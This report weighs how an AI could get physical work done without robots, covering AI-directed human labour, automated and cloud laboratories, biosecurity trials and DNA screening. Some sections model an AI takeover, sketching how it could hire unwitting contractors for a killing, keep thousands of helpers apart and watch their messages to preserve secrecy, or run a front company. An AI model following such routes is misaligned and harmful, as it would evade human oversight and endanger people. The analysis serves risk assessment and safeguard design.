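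One shop and one café are a small sample, and later models may manage better. Meanwhile, companies are giving AI narrower supervisory jobs. The University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes growing use of AI to monitor and evaluate employees.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

In AI-directed labour, people do physical work under moment-by-moment instruction from an AI. A worker would wear a camera and an earpiece, and the model would use the camera feed to compare the work with the plan, describe the next step and correct mistakes as they happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that a superintelligent AI could coach people who knew nothing about construction through every step by phone. He called such a worker a "moist robot".

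Parts of this already exist. Warehouse workers have long worn headsets that direct them to the next shelf. Gig workers now wear cameras while they wash dishes (Komando, 2026, *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*), though the recordings are for training robots and nobody is instructing the workers. It is unclear how much of a trade a novice could perform this way. An AI can tell a novice which part goes where, but a camera does not show how tight a bolt feels, and much of a welder's skill is tacit knowledge, practical ability that people acquire by doing the work.

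### Could it raise physical output tenfold?

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that AI-directed labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. It assumes AI so capable that human mental work has lost its value, which is not the case in 2026. The estimate multiplies a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations and two from a larger number of manual workers. This gives 12, which the note rounds to about 10.

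The figure for individual workers comes from studies in which a firm's best employees produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Coaching can close the part of that gap due to knowledge, but not the part due to strength, stamina or practised manual skill. Machines often set the pace on a production line, so a faster worker just waits longer. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggestions from an AI. The agents resolved roughly 15 per cent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among novices and almost none among the best. This supports Forethought's mechanism, since the AI passed on what good workers knew. The gain was far short of a doubling, but the study involved a much weaker AI and an office job.

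The factor of three for organisations has weaker support. Forethought takes it from the gap between top firms and average ones, but top firms may also have newer machines, better locations and stronger brands, which planning cannot copy quickly. They also attract better workers, so the first factor already includes some of the gap. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of management directly in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) by giving Indian textile plants months of free consulting. Productivity rose 17 per cent in the first year. A superhuman planner could reorganise whole supply chains, which no consultant can, but it would need more than ten times that gain to triple productivity.

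The last doubling assumes that office workers whose jobs have disappeared will take up manual work. They might be unwilling or physically unable, and they would need tools, vehicles and factory space. In a standard economic model with a fixed stock of equipment, output is proportional to labour raised to the power of labour's share of income. If that share is 0.6, twice as many workers produce about 1.5 times as much (2^0.6). The full doubling would require twice the equipment, which would have to be built first.

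If the three factors were 1.3, 1.5 and 1.5, output would roughly triple. Those numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure what a superhuman manager would achieve. Even a tripling would be a larger increase than the United States achieved during the mobilisation for the Second World War, when its industrial output about doubled between 1939 and 1944. The tenfold figure looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate, at least until new equipment arrives.

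### A job for a few unwitting contractors

In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died within the hour. Both women said they thought they were filming a prank for a video show, and that men they knew as producers had paid them for similar pranks before. Police arrested the women within days, but four North Korean suspects had already flown out. Malaysian prosecutors later dropped the murder charges.

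An AI could arrange something similar without being present. It would need only a little money, a false name and a story that stayed plausible until the job was done. If one contractor became suspicious, the AI could hire another, though a platform or the police might notice a pattern of odd requests.

However, the two women carried out only the last step. People who knew what they were doing had made the poison and brought it to the airport. Unwitting contractors are therefore most useful where the dangerous thing already exists, or where each person's part looks harmless. The killing also had only one victim. Killing thousands of people this way would require a weapon capable of it, and making one is much harder to disguise.

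### A job for thousands of people over years

Suppose an AI wants to build and run a chain of factories, and that this takes 5,000 people five years. At $40,000 a year, Forethought's figure for an American manual worker, wages alone would cost $1 billion. Earning that much would be far harder than selling candles at a profit, which Luna could not do.

Secrecy also becomes much harder to maintain. If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of exposing the project in any year, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). For five people working for a month, this is about 96 per cent even if *p* is as high as one in ten. For the factories, *nt* is 25,000, so the chance is about 8 per cent if *p* is one in 10,000 and practically zero if *p* is one in 1,000.

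The result depends heavily on *p*. David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), estimated from three exposed scandals that *p* could be as low as four in a million. At that value, the factories would have a 90 per cent chance of staying secret. But he counted very large groups as knowing each secret, including the whole staff of the US National Security Agency, which lowers the estimate. An AI could lower *p* by keeping helpers apart and watching their messages. The formula leaves out everyone else who might notice, such as neighbours, suppliers, banks and building inspectors.

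The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. The project had wartime censorship and the full authority of the US government, but Soviet spies inside it still passed on details of the bomb's design. An AI hiding from governments would not have that authority.

An AI that people willingly obey does not need to operate in secret. If a company's owners put it in charge, people will come to work for their wages, suppliers will deliver, and the police will protect the site. Five thousand employees would be an ordinary workforce, and a leak that an AI ran the company would not matter because this would already be public. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he expects superintelligent AI to begin in much this way, by paying millions of people to work in special economic zones.

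The firm's aims could still be secret, and its workers might have little chance of discovering them. Soldiers sometimes refuse an order to fire on a crowd because they can see what it will do, but a factory worker making pumps or circuit boards can't see what they will be used for. A worker who suspected something and quit would lose their wages, and the firm could hire a replacement. To stop the project, many people would have to refuse together, or a government would have to be willing to close a profitable business.

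An AI that openly employed people could therefore get enough labour for a gradual takeover without robots, but not for a takeover in which it killed those workers.

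## How automated laboratories work and what AI has done with them

An AI system that hired people for laboratory work would need trained staff, who are more likely than a courier to ask what a job is for. It would rely less on them in an automated laboratory, where machines do most of the handling. A laboratory is "self-driving" when software also chooses the next experiment. Some automated laboratories are cloud laboratories, which customers use remotely for a fee. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened one in March 2026 with prices from $39 a run, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

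### One cycle of the loop

People first set a goal and list what may vary, such as the ingredients, the temperature and the reaction time. A model proposes a batch of experiments within those limits. Software then checks the batch and turns it into instructions for each machine.

That translation used to be slow. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks preparing one experiment for a robot, according to Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد العلماء على التواصل مع الروبوتات*. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AutoDNA, in which a language model can do this work. The model reads an instrument's documentation and reduces its functions to simple commands. A machine that heats and cools samples, for example, gets one command to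 set the temperature and another to start. The model wrote working code when it had these commands, but without them it produced only a sketch of a program that no machine could run. With the commands, it also added an unrequested instruction to close the tubes and caught a missing step, without which the instruments would have measured empty wells.

Machines called liquid handlers then dispense exact amounts of fluid into the small wells of a plastic plate, often 384 at a time. Robot arms carry the plate to an incubator, which keeps it warm while the reaction runs, and then to an instrument that measures the result. WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) describes the arms at Ginkgo, which stand in glass cases with a track like an oversized toy train set running between them. The model uses the measurements to design the next batch.

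### Choosing the next experiment

There are usually far too many possible experiments to run them all. SAMPLE, a self-driving laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, could combine 34 DNA fragments into 1,352 different proteins. Its task was to find proteins that tolerate heat, and it started with measurements for only six, according to Chemistry World's *Autonomous platform engineers enhanced proteins*.

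Many such laboratories use a predictive model together with a selection rule. The model estimates the result of each untested option and the uncertainty of that estimate. The rule balances exploiting (testing what already looks best) and exploring (testing options whose predicted results are more uncertain). One common rule scores each option as μ + κσ, where μ is the estimate, σ is its uncertainty and κ sets how much the laboratory explores. Here is an invented example with three proteins, in which the figures are the temperatures they can survive, in °C.

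| Protein | Estimate (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Score if κ = 0 | Score if κ = 1 | Score if κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 60 | 61 | 63 |
| B | 58 | 4 | 58 | 62 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 8 | 50 | 58 | 74 |

If κ is 0, the laboratory tests A, which has the best estimate. If κ is 1, it tests B, and if κ is 3, it tests C, whose estimate is least certain. Suppose κ is 1 and the test shows that B survives only up to 55 °C. The model corrects its estimate for B and lowers its estimates for proteins that share fragments with B, and the laboratory tests A next. After a few such rounds, SAMPLE had found proteins that tolerated temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the six proteins it began with.

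A large language model can choose experiments without calculating any score. It reads the earlier results and writes the next batch, using what it learned from the scientific literature in training. This lets it design a first batch with no data, or suggest an ingredient that was not on the list. But it gives no reliable figure for its uncertainty, so researchers can't easily tell a deliberate risk from a poor guess.

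### Adam, Coscientist and the A-Lab

The closed loop is older than language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces it to Adam, a "robot scientist" first described in 2004, which generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. Its makers reported its discoveries in 2009, and manual experiments later confirmed them.

In 2023, a team at Carnegie Mellon University presented Coscientist, a laboratory system controlled by a language model. As *AutoLabs* explains, a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4 broke a chemical goal into steps, looked up the equipment's documentation and sent commands to the machines. Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *Is your lab up next for automation?*, says Coscientist optimised palladium-catalysed couplings, a standard way of joining two carbon-based molecules, without human intervention. The system did make the decisions itself, but people still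 moved the plates between devices.

The A-Lab at Berkeley, which bakes powders into inorganic materials, also dates from 2023. Its team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues replied in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that the lab had discovered no new materials.

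The dispute was over what the robots had made. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on the arrangement of its atoms. Many of the predicted compounds had two metals in a regular order, but a known material with the same metals in random positions can give almost the same pattern. The critics thought this explained about two-thirds of the claimed successes, and that the pattern-matching software had accepted poor matches. The paper was later corrected, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. The robots had mixed and baked the ingredients as designed, but an automated lab that misidentifies its products will also base its later experiments on those errors.

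### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo reported that GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells by mixing DNA with the protein-making machinery from broken-up bacteria. The mixture also contains dozens of other ingredients, whose interactions are hard to predict. The team chose a protein that glows green because an instrument can measure its quantity from its brightness.

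GPT-5 designed one plate at a time, with 78 different mixtures and four copies of each. A program rejected any design the machines could not carry out. The main experiment ran for six rounds over six months and covered 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures. The often-quoted figure of 36,000 covers everything the team ran, on more than 580 plates.

| Round | Plates | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
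| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without data; staff altered some stock solutions |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 received the first results |
| 3 | 64 | Staff began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 got internet access, analysis tools, fuller data and the paper with the best previous result; staff improved the DNA and the cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | No major change |
| 6 | 128 | The team selected designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning against an expert checklist |

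The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the previous best, from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Staff measured that result by hand in small tubes, where the reaction gets more oxygen. In the robots' plates, the same mixture produced about a tenth as much protein per litre.

According to the published numbers, the saving came roughly equally from a 27 per cent rise in the yield per litre and a fall in the cost of a litre of mixture from $1,676 to about $1,280. But more than four-fifths of the fall in the cost per litre came from using less cell extract and DNA, and the standard protocol put the same amount of each into every reaction. GPT-5 apparently did not choose these reductions, although its recipes had to keep the yield up with less of both.

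It is also hard to say how much the model contributed to the improvement in the fourth round, because many things changed at once. The team did not give a conventional optimisation program the same number of plates for comparison. The result is good evidence that a language model can run a long series of valid experiments and improve on a published recipe, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 did so better than older software would have.

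People did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote every robot protocol, prepared the cell extract and stock solutions, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40 per cent. Staff diluted some stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to reduce the solid material that formed in them. After that, the typical variation was 17 per cent.

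Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 tried to add so many new ingredients that the amount of water came out negative. The error rate is low partly because the checking program filtered out faulty designs. The team expected some to fail the check, so it asked for twice as many as it needed.

OpenAI acknowledges that it has shown the result for only one protein and one cell-free system. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, nine were detectable. OpenAI also says that models that improve laboratory protocols may matter for biosecurity. Both companies funded the work, and the paper had not been peer reviewed as of June, as WKNO noted.

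### Other results from 2026

AutoDNA, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University system that writes its own machine code, goes further than GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. In one test, its agents raised the yield of a DNA-making reaction to over 98 per cent, about as high as human specialists had achieved. They then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell. The system can also share machines between users. When one experiment needed a heater that was in use, AutoDNA rewrote the program for another instrument that could do the same job.

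The team published a later version in *Nature* in November 2026. Nakamura (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that the system stored digital data in DNA and read it back without error, which took 11,382 machine operations on more than 20 instruments. A run that long is impressive because, at a failure rate of one in 10,000 per operation and with nobody to fix anything, it would succeed only about a third of the time.

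Another group has used AI agents to improve an enzyme for reading DNA. After three rounds, their version made 37 per cent fewer reading errors than a commercial one, according to *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering*. The share of successful variants rose from about 60 to 70 per cent over those rounds, although improvements usually become harder to find in this kind of work.

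In materials science, a platform called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free light-emitting crystals brighter. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026) explains that the reactions take place in tiny flowing droplets that instruments measure as they pass. This gives a result every six minutes, while a plate at Ginkgo takes about a day. Scientists had chosen the starting materials and the property to improve. Any industrial use would need much more development.

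The evidence from chemistry is more modest. AutoLabs, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built on an OpenAI model, turned five requests of increasing difficulty into instructions for the laboratory's robot. All five involved mixing, heating or stirring. Chemists may therefore no longer need an engineer to set up routine work, but AutoLabs did not discover anything.

### Where the machines still need people

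All these systems work within a narrow set of operations. The machines at Ginkgo can run many kinds of experiment, but in the protein work GPT-5 could only choose how much of each listed ingredient to use. AutoDNA's agents have more freedom, but they can use only the DNA instruments on their platform. An experiment that needs an unusual container or a different kind of sample may require new hardware and weeks of testing.

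Automated laboratories also need people to restock the chemicals and plastic parts and maintain the instruments, as they do at AutoDNA and Ginkgo. The staff can be small. According to Scientific American, the Innovative Genomics Institute in California runs a $1 million automated system for studying gut microbes with one automation engineer and one microbiologist. But an AI in charge of such a laboratory would still be using other people's machines, and its experiments would stop soon after those two people stopped working.

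Breakdowns are frequent enough that the A-Lab has a routine for them. The robots halt when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out. At night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so a robot could press its start button.

Failures that do not stop the machines are harder to deal with. If a well contains no protein, the recipe may be bad, or a nozzle may have clogged. An experienced technician might notice that the liquid looks cloudy, but the model has only the sensor data. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* reports that AI agents still struggle with hands-on skill, ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting. More cameras and sensors would help with some of this. Until now, researchers at the A-Lab have known only what went into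 a furnace and what came out, so the lab is installing one that monitors the reaction as it happens.

The speed of an experiment also depends on how long the biology or chemistry takes. The protein reactions at Ginkgo usually needed 20 hours in the incubator, and up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. Human cells typically take about a day to divide, and a study of a treatment's effects on an animal over several months has to run for that long. A laboratory can run more of these experiments at once, but it cannot make each one finish sooner.

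### Faster cycles and better ideas

A project that needs *n* rounds, each with *d* hours of design and *m* hours of laboratory work, takes *n*(*d* + *m*) hours. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse results and design the next experiments. With a 20-hour reaction, 30 rounds would take 630 hours, or about 26 days. Designing the experiments instantly would save only about 30 hours, while a better hypothesis that reduced the number of rounds to 10 would shorten the project to under nine days.

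Most of the successes so far owe a lot to speed and volume. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* reports that Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, credits the 40 per cent saving to running experiments around the clock and sharing their data, rather than to a model smarter than scientists. Kelly sells automated laboratories, so he has reason to stress the machines, but his account fits the paper. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited". He thinks brute force will produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough.

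Some evidence suggests that AI can also supply the ideas. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how immunologists gave GPT-5 Pro their own experimental data. Within minutes, it offered an explanation they had missed. It also correctly predicted that a brief chemical treatment would make engineered immune cells better at killing cancer cells. This is a single case, and the paper includes less about ideas that did not work out.

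AI can also produce good hypotheses faster than anyone can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system that combined logical rules with a language model produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids. According to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* in The Brighter Side of News, the researchers tested hypotheses about five of those amino acids and found several interactions that had received little attention. More robots would have let them test more. The immunologists working with GPT-5 Pro did not need robots, because they could test its prediction at their own benches.

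## Whether automated laboratories bring biological weapons within an AI's reach

People who think an AI could cause a catastrophe without robots mainly cite biology. An attack on connected machinery damages only the sites the attacker reaches, and a hired courier delivers one parcel. A pathogen (a disease-causing microbe or virus) copies itself inside the people it infects, and they pass it on to others. A small physical act could therefore have a very large effect without any machine having to keep working afterwards.

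If each infected person infects *R* others on average, one case leads to *R*^*n* new cases in the *n*th round of infection. If *R* is 2, that is about a thousand new cases in the tenth round, a million in the twentieth and a billion in the thirtieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, and an outbreak dies out if *R* stays below 1. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

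Deliberate attacks have come nowhere near this. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained scientists among its members, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone with them. The question is how much AI and automated laboratories change the difficulties such groups face.

### Information, materials, skill and release

Anyone making a biological weapon needs to know what to make and how to make it. They also need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the weapon. AI and automation affect these barriers very differently.

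AI lowers the information barrier most. Language models can explain published research and answer follow-up questions, and more specialised models can design biological sequences. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the host mentions an experiment in which AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. Using such design tools normally takes expertise. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents could carry out the first steps of using them, which might reduce the expertise a person needs. They did not show that the agents could produce a working design, and they recommend testing that directly.

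An AI model cannot supply the physical materials for a weapon, so someone still has to obtain them. Most safeguards focus on suppliers because they can ask who is buying and why. Release also remains a physical act. It is easier with a contagious pathogen than with a poison, because infected people do most of the spreading, but AI has little to do with that difference.

Automation matters most because it could reduce the skill that laboratory work requires. This work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argued that robots could remove the need for this knowledge once language models could instruct them in plain language. It added that secrecy had made it hard for the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes to coordinate large teams. If software and robots let a few people do the work of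 many, a covert programme would have fewer members who could expose it.

If the four barriers are independent, the chance of overcoming them all is the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄. Doubling any one factor doubles the total, so AI can add risk even if the other barriers remain. If a group already had a 50 per cent chance of finding the right information, though, perfect advice could at most double its overall chance of success. AI could make a much larger difference for people who would otherwise have almost no chance of getting the information right, but they are also likely to lack skill and materials.

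### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI advice gives beginners practical skill comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they used does not cause disease. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

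The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

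They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial to make a further estimate. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and a slight harm, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users. The benefits also don't multiply from task to task. The same method gave a factor of 1.3 for the three central tasks together.

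People with AI did get further before failing. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of those with AI, 69 per cent kept human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they reached that goal about six days sooner. This task was supposed to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which suggests novices could learn some practical skills by watching others.

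SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. The participants' lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only barrier. This matters for forecasting because better models could correct the bad advice without any progress in robotics.

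The trial also made the work easier in some ways. Participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, funded the trial but had no authority over its design.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts benefit from AI earlier than novices do, and that studies should instead concentrate on people who could realistically carry out an attack. This is a good objection, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which many participants in the trial could not do. But experts are much rarer than novices, and the same model might help each of them less because they already have most of the relevant knowledge.

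### Larger gains on written and computer tasks

AI helps much more when the result is a document or an answer on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them.

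According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help, which fits poorly with the trial's main result. But that finding comes from internal studies, and the published summary gives too little detail to explain the difference.

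| Study | What participants did | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Completed three central laboratory tasks | 5.2 per cent succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent |
| Hong and colleagues, pooled estimate | Completed a typical laboratory task | About 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang | Solved biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
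| AISI | Wrote a feasible laboratory plan | Almost five times as likely |

The table suggests that test scores on a computer are a poor guide to what a beginner can do at a bench, but because the measures differ, it does not show exactly how much of the benefit disappears in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees without laboratory experience tried a routine task with bacteria, some of them with an AI model's help. The study started from the premise that lack of skill often hinders an untrained person more than lack of knowledge.

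Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, but the AI companies' own assessments are more recent. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has treated some of its models as "High" in biological capability since July 2025, at first as a precaution, without definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies were assessing their own products, but both have accepted extra restrictions because of their assessments.

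### Advice and the ability to carry out work

*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that debates about biological risk confuse advice with the ability to carry out scientific work. An agent connected to laboratory machines can run experiments, which a chatbot alone cannot, but only where the machines and procedures already exist. The paper therefore predicts that AI will help some people much more than others. It treats well-funded groups that can combine AI agents with suitable facilities, and some attacks on agriculture, as greater concerns than a lone amateur with a chatbot.

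Evidence from automated laboratories supports much of this. GPT-5 could run its long series of experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks only because the company had already built and staffed the laboratory. A group without a laboratory like that would have had only GPT-5's experimental designs.

The distinction is less clear when a person does the work, because good advice can improve practical skill, as it seems to have done for the people who learned to keep cells alive in the trial. Advice from a model that could watch through a camera and correct mistakes immediately would also make its user more skilled. The trial's participants used typed questions and photographs, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a photograph. The position paper may therefore underestimate the help that better instruction could give people who have access to an ordinary laboratory but no robots.

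The trial also does not test the paper's main concern, because none of its participants belonged to a well-funded group with its own scientists. Experiments with trained teams would be more informative but harder to run safely and to publish.

### How many cloud laboratories there are

A cloud laboratory could, in principle, provide the facilities that a novice or an AI lacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described one provider, Transcriptic, a start-up founded in 2012 that built robotic biology laboratories for customers to use on demand. The Guardian reported in 2022 that anyone with a laptop and a credit card could in theory pay to use a cloud laboratory. In 2026 the author Rob Reid said on Sam Harris's podcast that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" such laboratories.

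That number is probably far too high. A RAND survey from April 2025 identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide. Most appear to run their equipment for internal use, and only a handful sell general access to outside scientists. The total depends partly on the definition, because some other companies use the term "cloud laboratory" for more specialised services in which people still do much of the work.

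Access also involves more than opening an account and placing an order. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe the usual process in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*. Customers give personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information, then specify the experiment in the provider's software. They may send samples or use materials that the provider stocks. The laboratory returns data and ships physical products only in certain cases.

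New customers usually have to work with the provider's engineers to adapt an experiment to its machines, and the engineers will want to know what the experiment is for. Contracts at one provider reportedly start at more than $250,000 a year. Ginkgo charges only $39 a run for standard tests, but for those the company has already decided what its machines will do. These services suit customers who want to repeat similar experiments many times, and are a poor fit for unusual work that someone needs to do only once.

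Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud laboratory could help develop and test a weapon but is highly unlikely to produce one on a military scale without detection. Customers still need enough laboratory knowledge to define an experiment and anticipate how it might fail. A state with a small research team could gain more than a private group, because it would have other ways to carry out the remaining steps.

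An AI acting alone would face the same process with fewer advantages. It would need a credible identity and affiliation, money, and answers to the staff's questions, and it would receive mostly data. If the laboratory shipped something, a person would have to receive it and act on it. Automated laboratories therefore reduce the number of skilled helpers an AI would need, but they don't yet let it do without people. An AI would be in a stronger position if a legitimate company had put it in charge of the company's own laboratory, because the staff would expect its orders and routinely restock the machines.

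The number of cloud laboratories could also grow quickly. *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), a summary by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), describes a bill that would direct the National Science Foundation to establish a national network of them. In September 2026, two Republican House committee chairs asked federal agencies about security risks in biotechnology and listed automated laboratories among the advances that concerned them, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026).

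### Checks on customers and orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA are a natural place for safeguards because they turn digital designs into physical material. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains how they screen orders. The company compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. The same check applies whether a person or an AI placed the order. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory. This would place little burden on their own companies, since it would fall mainly on DNA suppliers.

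The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy replaces a 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

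NTI considers the system workable but objects that its legal force comes only from federal funding. A later administration could revise the system, and NIST's part depends on funding from Congress. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to the rest of the market, and major American DNA companies have endorsed such legislation. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns that congressional gridlock could delay these laws and that the industry could gain too much influence over its own regulation.

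National rules also cover only part of an international trade. ChinaTalk argues that the United States and China should discuss screening in their AI talks, because screening would not require either country to slow its AI development. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts under way.

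It is also hard to decide which sequences are dangerous. AI can design sequences that do not closely resemble anything in nature, so regulators want suppliers to judge what a sequence does as well as what it looks like. In October, before the new policy appeared, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers faced such a standard without the guidance the government had promised. Stricter screening will also stop more legitimate orders, and medical research depends on getting DNA quickly. Sentinel Bio tries to balance these demands in its goals for 2030, which Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while legitimate buyers still get material cheaply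 and easily.

Cloud laboratories can run similar checks on their customers and can examine experimental instructions as well as materials. Export controls sometimes apply to them too. Brockmann and colleagues explain that sending a listed pathogen, toxin or chemical to a laboratory in another country may require a licence, and so may sending back the products. Controls can also cover data, software and technical help. But officials have to decide many cases individually, and a start-up that thinks of itself as a digital service may not know that the rules apply to it. SIPRI's researchers recommend that governments contact such companies directly.

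*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that in laboratories run by AI agents, a person should have to authorise every high-risk experiment. It also recommends limits on what an agent can buy by itself, and physical interlocks that work independently of the software. No general law in the United States requires these measures. Requiring human approval for every experiment would be hard, since nobody could have reviewed each of GPT-5's tens of thousands of mixtures at Ginkgo in detail. Approval makes more sense for a new type of experiment, a new material or the shipment of a product. Even then, it may be unclear who is responsible for a decision when agents work across several institutions, as *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) points out.

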